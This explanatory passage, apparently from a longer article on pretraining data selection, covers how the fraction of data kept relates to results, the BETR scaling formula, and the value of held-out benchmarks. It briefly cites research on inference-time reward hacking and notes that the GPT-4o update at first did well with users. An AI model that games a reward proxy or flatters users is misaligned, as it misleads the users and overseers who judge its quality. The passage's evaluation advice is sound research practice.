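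A developer should also plot results against the fraction kept, starting at 100%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four possible curves for the true reward as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Testing only two fractions can't distinguish all four. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so the developer needs to repeat some of them. The BETR researchers trained ten models on one dataset to measure this variation.

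The plot may look different for larger models. With BETR, keeping 3% was best for training runs of 10²⁰ operations, and the researchers estimate that 30% would be best at 10²³. If *C* is the number of operations, they fit the best percentage as

0.00004 × *C*^0.25,

so ten times the computing power means keeping about 1.8 times as much. This formula would call for no filtering at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but that is thousands of times beyond the runs it is based on, and the researchers warn that the curve may change shape. They also found a much slower shift when the model stayed the same size and only trained for longer.

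Calian and colleagues found that the best setting stayed the same from 50 million to a billion parameters, whereas the BETR formula would increase the fraction kept by a factor of about 4.5 over that range. They tried only five settings, and their scores measure something different, so both results could be right. A developer using a small model to choose a threshold for a large one should test at least two sizes first.

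Finally, curators should keep some measures out of data selection. Xie recommends a second set of benchmarks for this, since BETR's results on the ten targeted benchmarks gave no sign of the loss on the other 39. User approval needs an independent check too. Xie considers overfitting to benchmarks less serious than it seems because the real test is how a model serves its users, but the GPT-4o update did well with users at first.

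A held-out measure loses its value if developers consult it too often. Suppose 20 filters are equally good, and chance alone moves each result by about half a point. The best of the 20 will look nearly a full point better than average, and a developer who chooses it has begun selecting on the measure that was supposed to be separate. Similarly, anything graders see during training stops being an independent check on the model once it affects their scores.
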